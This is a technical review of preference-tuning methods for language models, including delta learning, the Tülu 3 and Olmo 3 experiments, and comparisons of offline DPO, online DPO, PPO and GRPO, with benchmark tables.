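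Good settings also failed to carry over to new data. When Mahadik and colleagues used the best combination for the Olmo 3 pairs on UltraFeedback, it was the worst of the nine they compared for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. A paper that borrows its DPO settings from work on other data could therefore be comparing its new loss with a poorly tuned version of DPO.

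## Learning from the difference between two answers

DPO settings that work on one dataset can fail on another, so the preference pairs matter at least as much as the loss. Developers have mostly tried to collect the best chosen answers they can get, usually from much larger models. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) questioned whether this is necessary in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, even when the better answer is no better than what the model already writes. If they are right, preference tuning can use data that would be useless or harmful to imitate.

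### The hypothesis

Let μ(*x*, *y*) be the quality of answer *y* to prompt *x*, by whatever standard the developer cares about. The hypothesis is that there are natural pairs, with μ(*x*, *y_w*) > μ(*x*, *y_l*), that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen answer is no better than the model's current ability, so SFT on it harms the model or at best does nothing.
2. Preference tuning on the pair still improves the model, beyond the quality of the chosen answer.

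This is a claim about some pairs, and a developer still has to find out which ones.

Delta learning is different from distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one. Most public preference datasets mix the two. If a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers and an 8-billion-parameter model improves after DPO on them, the smaller model may just have learned to imitate the larger one's better answers. Testing the hypothesis properly requires chosen answers that are no better than what the model can already write.

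The gradient of the DPO loss suggests how such answers could help. It raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, so the effects of whatever they have in common mostly cancel out. If the chosen answers contain fewer arithmetic errors, for example, the remaining update favours fewer errors, and the model may end up making fewer than the chosen answers contain. The direction of the update doesn't depend on how good the chosen answer is in absolute terms.

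### Three controlled experiments

For the simplest test, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced 5.9 on average before training. They then trained it on answers with fixed numbers of headings:

| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
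| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on three-heading answers lowered the number of headings, as expected from imitation. DPO with three-heading answers preferred over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels cut the number to 1.1, and pairs without a difference had almost no effect. The result therefore depends on the direction of the difference rather than being a general effect of DPO.

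This is strong evidence that a model can go beyond its chosen answers, but also a warning, because nobody wants 81 headings. The pairs indicate a direction and give no hint of where to stop. (SFT can overshoot too, as the jump to 24.6 after training on nine-heading answers shows.)

The other two experiments used ordinary quality, averaged over eight benchmarks of knowledge, maths, coding, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following. In one, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. The remaining chosen answers came from weaker, older models. In the other, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts itself, and its smaller 3-billion-parameter sibling supplied the rejected answers. The chosen answers were then exactly as good as the model's own, because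 they *were* the model's own. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on the weak UltraFeedback answers | 56.1 |
| DPO on the weak UltraFeedback pairs | 64.5 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers over the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the smaller model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

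SFT on the weak answers made the model worse. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 24.9% to 8.9%, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 26.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model followed a similar pattern, averaging 57.8 before training, 54.0 after SFT and 59.0 after DPO.

The gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points for the larger model are small, and variation between training runs could account for much of them. Reversing the labels lowered the score, leaving it 1.1 points below the correctly labelled run, which is some evidence that the gains are real. Both Llama models had probably already been preference-tuned, which may have left less to gain.

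### The Tülu 3 recipe with weaker answers

The larger test used Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's 2024 recipe. Its preference data starts from about 271,000 prompts. *When Data is the Algorithm* classifies 38% of them as requests for information and 17% as involving maths. Several models answer the prompts, including Llama and Qwen models with around 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scores the answers. The scoring alone costs roughly $10,000. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen answer and a lower-scoring one becomes the rejected answer. Training the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint on these pairs with DPO produces the Tülu 3 DPO model.

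Geng and colleagues kept the 8-billion-parameter checkpoint and the prompts but replaced all the answers. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model wrote every chosen answer and its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling every rejected one. No judge looked at the pairs, because the recipe simply assumes that the larger model's answer is better. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation. They also tried two other pairs of small models. In the table, the figures in brackets are the scores of the model that wrote the chosen answers:

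| Preference data | Average of 11 tests | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) | IFEval (explicit instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 (45.8) | 79.8 (66.2) | 39.9 (41.6) | 72.5 (44.2) |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 (55.5) | 81.5 (75.7) | 40.9 (39.6) | 75.0 (76.5) |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 (57.5) | 83.4 (77.7) | 42.6 (63.1) | 78.6 (64.0) |
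| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 80.4 |

The cheaper Qwen pairs matched the original preference data on the Tülu checkpoint. Geng and colleagues got a similar result with OLMo 2 7B, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with its original preference data. SimPO also worked, though its average of 62.4 on the Tülu checkpoint was a point below DPO's.

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is no stronger than the checkpoint on average, but it is twice as good at competition maths, so the rise in MATH could be partly ordinary distillation. Instruction following gives clearer evidence, because the checkpoint gained seven points even though the Qwen model was seven points worse than it. The row with the weakest teachers is the most convincing. Qwen 1.5B was about 10 points behind the checkpoint on GSM8K and 27 behind on IFEval, yet DPO on its answers improved the checkpoint's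 scores on both, though only slightly on IFEval.

The assumption that the bigger model gives the better answer was fairly accurate. GPT-4o's labels matched it on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on those labels instead gave an average of 62.9. Public preference datasets can be similarly noisy. *When Data is the Algorithm* compared the labels in five of them with the judgments of a separate reward model. In four, including Tülu 3's, only 70–80% of the labels matched.

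Length probably doesn't explain the gains, since the chosen Qwen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. The smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Geng and colleagues read through the pairs and found that the larger model was more often right on maths and code and gave more detail on factual questions. On questions with short answers, it sometimes wrote out its reasoning where the smaller one gave only the result. A model that already knows how to reason step by step could benefit from training that encourages it to do so more often, even if the example reasoning is mediocre.

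The difference between two models can also include bad traits. Qwen 3B was easier to trick into unsafe answers than Qwen 1.5B, and after DPO on pairs of their answers, the trained model resisted 74.7% of such attempts, down from 90.1%. This difference doesn't fully explain the drop, because resistance also fell with the Llama pairs, where the larger model was more resistant. Sycophancy could spread through pairs in the same way.

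### How large the difference has to be

To find out what makes a pair useful, Geng and colleagues paired answers from seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained the Tülu checkpoint on all 21 possible pairings. GPT-4o rated a sample of 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. Results improved with the gap between the two models' average ratings until it reached about 0.55, and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve. Its chosen answers had an average rating of 4.44, compared with 3.98 for Qwen 3B's, but the gaps in both datasets were large enough to be in the range where results had levelled off.

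The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, but raising it above the checkpoint's own level made little further difference. Pairs with Qwen 1.5B's answers as the chosen ones helped less than the gap between the two answers would predict, probably because that model was so much weaker than the checkpoint.

SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the checkpoint, and it helped more the stronger that model was. Even so, DPO with Qwen 3B's answers as the chosen ones beat SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers. The comparison favours DPO somewhat, because Geng and colleagues used the best-performing pairing for each chosen model. The checkpoint had also already been trained on answers from people and GPT-4o, which left less room for further SFT to improve it.

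The checkpoint got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of the 32- or the 14-billion-parameter model. In both pairings the preferred answers were better, but the rejected ones were still far better than anything the checkpoint would normally write. The probabilities of both answers fell during training, which is another case of likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect it does more harm here because the training pushes the checkpoint away from good answers.

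### A proof for a simple classifier

Geng and colleagues also proved that the idea works in logistic regression, where they could calculate the effect of training. Each input *x* is a list of *d* random numbers, and its true label is yes or no depending on which side of a plane, defined by a vector θ\*, it lies. A model is another such vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between the two, falling from 100% at 0° to 50% at 90°. A student with 80% accuracy is 36° from θ\*, and two teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° away.

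For each input, the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label, *y_c*, to the worse teacher's, *y_r*:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

If the two teachers give the same label, the two terms cancel and the student doesn't change. If their labels differ, the student moves towards the better teacher's label. Averaged over many inputs, the student's update points in the direction θ_c − θ_r, where both teacher vectors have length 1.

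Write α_0, α_c and α_r for the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with θ\*. The part of the update that points towards θ\* is then proportional to α_c − α_r, which is 0.588 − 0.309 = 0.279 in the example. It is positive whenever the better teacher really is better, even if the student outperforms both. The student initially improves if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 N > 0$$

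where *N* measures how much the update reinforces errors that the student already makes. With random teachers and a large *d*, *N* is usually close to zero, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For the accuracies above and *d* greater than 2,000, at least 90% of teacher pairs satisfy the condition.

An improvement can still be very small. The geometry gives the accuracy that the 80% student could reach if its errors were unrelated to the teachers' errors:

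| | Teachers' errors unrelated to each other | Teachers' errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, stopped at the best moment | 80.2% | 87.4% |
| Preferences, continued indefinitely | 57.0% | 85.0% |
| Imitating the better teacher, stopped at the best moment | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Imitating the better teacher, continued indefinitely | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Preferences barely help when the teachers' errors are unrelated, which is the case the theorem about random teachers covers. Briefly imitating the 70% teacher would help more. Preferences are clearly better only if the two teachers make similar mistakes, because subtracting one from the other then removes those mistakes and leaves mostly the useful part. Two models from the same family, trained on similar data, probably share many mistakes, which may be a good reason to take both answers from one family.

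The proof shows that a model can learn from two weaker teachers, but not how much a language model will gain. It covers only a linear classifier, and its loss leaves out DPO's reference model and sigmoid. The proof also predicts that a larger gap will keep helping, whereas the gains in the Qwen experiments levelled off.

The prediction that too much training is harmful holds for real models. When Ettinger and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. The score on a maths competition was still rising when those two began to fall, so no single stopping point was best for all three.

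### Olmo 3: the chosen-only control

The Olmo 3 team adopted delta learning for its preference stage and checked it against the chosen-only control. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, both with their reasoning written out. Starting from a development version of the 7-billion-parameter Think model, Ettinger and colleagues ran either SFT on the chosen answers or DPO on the pairs. They report averages over ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and instruction following:

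| | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 |
| More SFT, on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |
| Qwen3 32B (wrote the chosen answers) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (wrote the rejected answers) | 35.1 |

More SFT lowered the score on all ten tests. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, it fell from 67.0 to 55.1, while DPO raised it to 72.6. But DPO lowered the checkpoint's scores for knowledge and for one of the reasoning tests by about a point, and its instruction-following score from 79.7 to 75.2, slightly below the score after the extra SFT.

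This is some of the best evidence that preference tuning adds something beyond imitation. It does not test whether weak chosen answers are enough, because the chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B, which outscored the checkpoint by 13 points.

That makes the failure of SFT surprising, particularly since SFT on stronger models' answers helped in the Tülu experiments. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the chosen answers were worse than the examples the checkpoint had already learned from. This is plausible because many of those examples came from the much larger DeepSeek R1, and the team had discarded coding and instruction-following examples that failed its checks. The chosen answers had only been filtered for topic and for mentions of other models' identities. But poor SFT settings or the lack of a reference model could also explain part of the drop, so the 8.4-point difference between the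 two runs probably overstates what the contrast alone contributed. DPO's 2.6-point gain over the checkpoint is a safer measure of what the stage achieved.

### Olmo 3: better rejected answers and no extra gain

The Instruct version of Olmo 3 provides a more direct test of the rejected answers. The team tried to modernise the pipeline behind its OLMo 2 preference data, which worked much like Tülu 3's. It replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and brought in newer, more capable models to write the answers. The results, averaged over nine tests, were:

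| Preference data for the 7B Instruct model | Average | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| Older OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| Updated pipeline | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| Updated pipeline, always including weak models | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| The last two combined | 60.4 | 49.8 |

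The upgrade took more effort and did not improve the average over the older data, although the model still scored 3.5 points higher than the SFT checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues think the new models were all so good that the two answers in a pair hardly differed. When they made the rejected answers worse, the average rose by two points.

The averages hide large differences between tests, though. The updated pipeline's better answers and better judge helped with chat, raising the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points over the older data, but reasoning and instruction following each fell by about 4 points. Combining the two sources raised the average by 2.8 points, and about two thirds of that rise came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning problems. The combined data scored 66.9 on that test, against 49.5 for the Qwen3 pairs alone and 53.6 for the updated pipeline.

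Adding more prompts from a subject did not reliably improve the model in that subject. Extra coding prompts lowered the coding scores, perhaps because the two answers to those prompts did not differ in a way that mattered for the tests. The chosen answer also tended to be longer than the rejected one in the Qwen3 pairs, unlike in the Qwen 2.5 pairs from the Tülu experiments. In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, it was more than 500 tokens longer. To avoid teaching the model to ramble, the team limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat data.

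### When SFT does as well or better

The gain from preference pairs can be negligible. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions from the site Quora mean the same thing. Accuracy was 89.46% with DPO alone, 89.87% with SFT alone and 90.05% with SFT followed by DPO. Adding DPO to SFT therefore gained about 73 correct answers on the 40,430 question pairs in the development set. The study also used this set to pick the best checkpoints, and it ran each method only once.

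This result may depend much more on the task than on model size. The task has only two possible answers, so when SFT raises the probability of the correct label, the probability of the wrong one falls by the same amount, and the rejected answer adds no information. Open-ended writing can go wrong in many ways, and SFT on a good answer doesn't single out any of them.

Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, found a case where DPO did clearly worse than SFT. They sampled eight answers to each question from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and kept only the questions that the model got right every time. Every pair therefore consisted of two correct answers, and the label depended on some other sign of quality. The model judged its own answers, or a larger Qwen3 model judged them, or the answer with the most confident next-token predictions became the chosen one. The two tasks were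 long chains of additions and subtractions, and GSM8K:

| Training | Chain sums (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.6 | 67.8 |
| SFT on correct answers | 19.4 | 68.1 |
| DPO, random labels | – | 67.7 |
| DPO, the model's own judgements | 14.0 | 69.3 |
| DPO, most confident answer chosen | 16.3 | 71.2 |
| DPO, Qwen3-30B's judgements | – | 75.5 |

On chain sums, SFT beat both versions of DPO. On GSM8K, SFT had almost no effect, while DPO with a strong judge gained nearly eight points, even though both answers in each pair were correct. Random preference labels had no effect, so the gain came from the judge's choices.

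Bad labels seem to explain the weak results with self-judging on only one of the two tasks. On GSM8K, the model's rankings had a slight negative correlation (−0.2) with the stronger judge's, and a different method that learned from the full ranking of all eight answers dropped to 55.4% when it used the model's own rankings. On chain sums, the self-judgements were somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.19, but this was the task where self-judged DPO fell behind SFT.

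The starting point may matter more. Hiss and colleagues used DPO in place of SFT on a base model, whereas Olmo 3 used it after SFT. A model that solves only a tenth of the sums may benefit most from seeing correct solutions repeatedly. The best method on chain sums, at 29.3%, combined a ranking loss with an SFT term. None of the DPO runs, including one that paired correct answers with incorrect ones, made much difference to the instruction-tuned version, which already scored 84.3% on GSM8K.

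### What could reconcile the results

The mixed results make more sense when both answers are compared with what the model would write itself. If the chosen answer is much better than the model's own, the model can learn by imitating it, and SFT on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers improved the Tülu checkpoint. If the rejected answer is worse than the model's own, training can safely push the model away from it. DPO causes problems when both answers are better than the model's own, as with the 72B-over-32B pairs, because it pushes the model away from text that SFT could have used as a good example. DPO may also do harm when the two answers are nearly the same, as in the refusal experiment described earlier.

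This account doesn't settle whether the quality of the chosen answer matters more than the size of the gap. Many developers act as though quality matters more, and the weak results with Qwen 1.5B's answers give some support for that view. The Olmo 3 comparison doesn't separate the two factors, since its best pairs combined very good chosen answers with very bad rejected ones. The experiment with 21 pairings doesn't fully separate them either, because all the models belonged to one family and a better chosen answer often came with a larger gap.

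A cleaner experiment would vary the quality of the chosen answers and the size of the gap between chosen and rejected answers separately. It would also need to start from several checkpoints with different amounts of SFT. If delta learning helps mainly once further imitation stops helping, DPO's advantage over further SFT should grow with the amount of earlier SFT. If delta learning depends mainly on the pairs, that advantage should change little across checkpoints.

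## Fresh answers and stored answers: PPO and DPO compared

Olmo 3's DPO stage used preference pairs that other models had written before the stage began. PPO instead learns from answers that the model in training has just written. A plain comparison of PPO with DPO therefore changes both the algorithm and the source of the answers, so if PPO does better, either could be the reason.

### Offline, iterative and online training

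*On-policy data* are answers sampled from the model being trained. Stored answers from people or other models are off-policy, and the model's own answers become off-policy after enough updates. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat this as a matter of degree, counting how many parameter updates pass before the copy of the model that writes the answers receives the latest parameters. In *online* training, it receives them after every update. In *offline* training, it never receives them, or the answers come from another source. *Iterative* training is in between. The model typically trains on a whole set of pairs, writes new answers to the prompts, and repeats the process.

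PPO has to stay near the online end because its clipping works only when the model that wrote an answer differs little from the one learning from it. DPO's loss doesn't depend on where the answers came from, so developers can run it online or offline. In online DPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become the preference pair. This requires the reward model and the sampling that DPO was designed to avoid, but not PPO's value function.

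Fresh answers can be used with or without fresh human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that Anthropic used both in 2022, retraining its reward models and language models roughly every week on new human feedback. The online DPO experiments described below use a fixed reward model, so training adds no new information about people's preferences, and it isn't obvious why fresh answers should help.

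### Why fresh answers could help

One reason is that fresh answers contain the model's current mistakes. Suppose a model opens 30% of its answers with a needless apology but no stored answer does, so no stored pair directly discourages the habit. If the model writes eight new answers, there is a 94% chance that at least one contains the apology, and a competent reward model can give that answer a lower score. Stored pairs can also waste training on errors the model no longer makes.

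Another reason is coverage. If DPO raises the probability of an answer missing from the stored data, as in Xu and colleagues' counterexample, that answer will appear in the model's own samples once it becomes common. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that, with large enough batches, each update produces a model whose answers cover the target better, which reduces the error of the next update.

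Xu and colleagues tested this on SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people compared answers for both helpfulness and safety. They started from a Llama 2 7B model that had been through SFT only on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so the stored answers were unlike its own. Separate scoring models gave these results, with helpfulness measured relative to an existing safety-trained model:

| Training | Safe answers (%) | Helpfulness |
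|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO on the stored pairs | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| The same, after extra SFT on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7 | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, two rounds | 99.7 | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5 | 1.69 |

Two rounds of new answers fixed the safety problem but did not improve helpfulness, so fresh answers don't explain all of PPO's lead here. Cleaning the stored data also helped. When Xu and colleagues removed pairs in which both answers were unsafe, DPO after the extra SFT scored 80.8% on safety and 2.46 on helpfulness, a higher helpfulness score than that of the PPO model in the table.

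Training a model only on its own answers is also limiting, because it never sees the kinds of answers it doesn't write. Stored answers from a stronger model can include them.

### The argument that judging is easier than writing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why online training should help when its reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO could use directly. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do, and sampling new answers adds none. They prove that online training and DPO lead to the same policy if training finds the exact optimum and the reward model and language model can express the same set of reward functions.

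Their experiments disagree with the theorem. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used DPO throughout, so a difference between optimisers couldn't affect the result. One arm used the stored human comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on those comparisons, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the language model, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest. Both arms started from the same SFT checkpoint and took the same number of steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate was 10 to 12 points higher with fresh summaries, and the gap stayed about the same when they reduced the amount of human data. (They call this online DPO, but it is closer to one round of iterative training.)

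They then tried to rule out explanations for the result. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed it, which counts against the idea that more fresh samples make the optimisation easier. Both arms had the same constraint on distance from the reference model, so better control of that distance couldn't explain the result either.

The explanation they favour assumes that the rule for judging an answer is simpler than the rule for writing a good one, and that neural networks, even large ones, can learn simple rules from fewer examples. To judge a summary, a model might mainly need to check that it includes the main point and invents nothing, but to write one it has to choose dozens of words in order, and the value of each depends on what can still follow. DPO has to learn this harder skill directly from the comparisons, because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens. A reward model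 learns the simpler rule first, and online training then only has to find a policy that does well under it.

Several results fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the language model picked the best of its summaries about as well as reward models of the same size. Reward models that had to add up scores token by token were worse at predicting held-out human choices. If the account is right, the online advantage should also vanish when judging is as hard as writing. It shrank to about one point for two-word summaries and disappeared when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human-written summary.

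The ROUGE-L result may have a simpler explanation, though. A reward model that hasn't memorised the human-written summaries can't score overlap with them well, and fresh answers with poor labels shouldn't help on any task. The two-word task may also leave less room for one method to beat another. All these experiments concern summarisation, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

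One of their results supports the simpler idea that the model's current answers matter. They built a stored dataset from the SFT checkpoint's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. Sampling from that checkpoint again and labelling the new summaries with a reward model gave no advantage over offline DPO, but sampling from the model after offline DPO still improved it.

### PPO against DPO in 2024

The best-known comparisons of PPO and DPO are from 2024 and used models that are now old. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations, and evaluated the results with a separate reward model. They also trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. The APPS figures are the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved. For CodeContest, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit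 up to ten that passed the public tests.

| | Dialogue (reward score) | APPS, introductory (%) | APPS, competition (%) | CodeContest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO, stored pairs | 0.611 | – | – | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

In dialogue, PPO, DPO and iterative DPO all improved on SFT. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to the SFT checkpoint's in 58% of cases and the checkpoint's in 13%, with the rest tied. For DPO, the figures were 53% and 16%. In direct comparisons, PPO beat DPO by 42% to 30% and iterative DPO by 36% to 28%. Iterative DPO closed about three fifths of the gap in reward score between DPO and PPO, so much of PPO's advantage in dialogue may have come from training on fresh answers.

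The programming results look much worse for DPO but are harder to interpret. After one pass through the data, the DPO model produced meaningless snippets, which suggests that the training run had collapsed. PPO's reward came from running the programs against tests, so this part of the experiment is closer to RLVR than to learning from preferences. PPO's gain also depended on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO scored 29.4% on the introductory problems, slightly below the SFT checkpoint's 30.0%.

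PPO needed careful set-up as well. With a batch size of 64 and no refinements, it lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's introductory score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages within each batch brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model towards the trained one gave the final 44.4%.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, give a better idea of how much the algorithm matters compared with everything else. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT checkpoint and changed the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts in turn. The scores average six skills, measured with eleven benchmarks:

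| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 56.8 |
| DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena (2024) | 51.5 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 58.1 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback, 13B reward model | 62.2 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback, 70B reward model | 62.8 |
| The same, with more maths and coding prompts | 62.4 |

The choice of data changed the average score by up to 9.5 points and determined whether DPO helped. Training on the Chatbot Arena votes made the model worse overall because its safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. With UltraFeedback, DPO improved on SFT by 4.2 points and PPO by 5.4.

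PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher than DPO across five datasets when both methods used the same labelled pairs. It was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 better at reasoning, but 2.5 worse at truthfulness. PPO-trained models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning. PPO's reported 2.3-point lead in safety comes entirely from an older set of Chatbot Arena votes, where it reduced safety less than DPO did. On the other four datasets, PPO was very slightly worse on safety.

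The larger reward model was clearly better at picking good answers. Using it to choose the best of 16 answers from the SFT checkpoint improved scores on a subset of the benchmarks by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. But after PPO training, the overall scores with the two reward models differed by only 0.6 points. Most of that difference came from GSM8K, where the score was 53% with the smaller reward model and 58% with the 70-billion-parameter one.

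Extra prompts helped only when they closely matched the test. PPO raised the GSM8K score from the SFT checkpoint's 46% to 62% when it used GSM8K's training questions as prompts and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Fresh sampling has an advantage here because the questions needed no stored answers or preference labels.

The pattern was similar with Llama 3 8B. The SFT checkpoint averaged 61.3, DPO 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with the larger reward model.

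### Online DPO and GRPO since 2025

Newer comparisons usually include GRPO, which replaces PPO's value function with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. If four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, before any further scaling.

Lanchantin and colleagues provide the clearest test of fresh answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied only how often the copy that wrote the answers received new parameters. Even in the offline runs, the answers came from the starting model, so the comparison isn't between the model's own answers and someone else's. They trained separate models for maths, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where a reward model scored them:

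| | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new parameters every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points in maths and by much more in chat. Online DPO and GRPO were about equal in maths, and each scored higher on one of the chat tests. In maths, giving the answer-generating model new parameters only every 100 updates was enough to score 58.9%, but the same interval made chat training unstable.

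The chat gains probably overstate the improvement, because the reward model gave higher scores to long answers and the trained models' answers grew longer. AlpacaEval 2 does correct for length, though, and the team considered length when selecting checkpoints. Training with online DPO on chat alone also lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Since the starting model was an instruct model, the table doesn't measure the gain over pure imitation.

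In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then trained it with GRPO against a reward model on about 7,500 real user prompts. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning first, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 26.8% after SFT to 46.7% after GRPO. Its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose only from 15.6% to 17.7%. They also ran PPO and DPO on fresh answers with the same reward model, and GRPO gave the best overall results.

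PPO and GRPO seem to perform similarly when the reward is the same. *AgentArk* (2026) compared them using a reward model that scores steps of reasoning, and found differences of less than 0.7 points on school maths and medical questions, mostly in PPO's favour.

Online training doesn't always help. In Li's experiments on school maths, GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter instruct model's score from 31.2% to 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for SFT on correct solutions and 49.1% for DPO. But on harder competition problems, all the methods tested scored within 0.6 points of each other. With a model a third of the size, GRPO was slightly worse than both SFT and DPO. Two GRPO variants did far worse than the standard version at both sizes, and one of them reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to 5.2%. Li didn't run GRPO on the larger models.

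*CroCo* (2026) reports a case in which offline DPO outperformed online DPO. In its multilingual experiments, offline DPO rose about 0.6 points above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while online DPO remained within 0.2 points of the baseline throughout. Both used the same reward model. The paper's explanation is that online training keeps exploiting the reward model's biases as the answers change, whereas offline training uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed set of answers. That is plausible given what is known about over-optimisation, but the gap is small, and the comparison doesn't test the explanation separately.

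Comparisons can also be unfair when one method has information that the other lacks. *DDO-RM* (2026) proposes a method that uses a reward model, and acknowledges that beating DPO, which has no such model, is not a fair test. A fair comparison would be with PPO using the same reward model, prompts and number of generated answers. By that standard, Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison of offline and online DPO is fairly strong, because both used the same source of labels. Comparing DPO on a small stored dataset with GRPO using a powerful public reward model would show much less, because the reward model may have been trained on far more preference comparisons than the dataset contains.

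Better offline losses might still narrow the gap, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues. Developers can often use such losses on fresh answers too.

### The cost of fresh answers

The methods make different demands during training:

| | Needs a reward model or checker | Trains a value function | Generates answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | no | no | no |
| Online DPO | yes | no | at least two per prompt |
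| GRPO | yes | no | a group per prompt |
| PPO | yes | yes | at least one per prompt |

(Offline DPO may still need a reward model beforehand, if nobody has labelled the pairs.)

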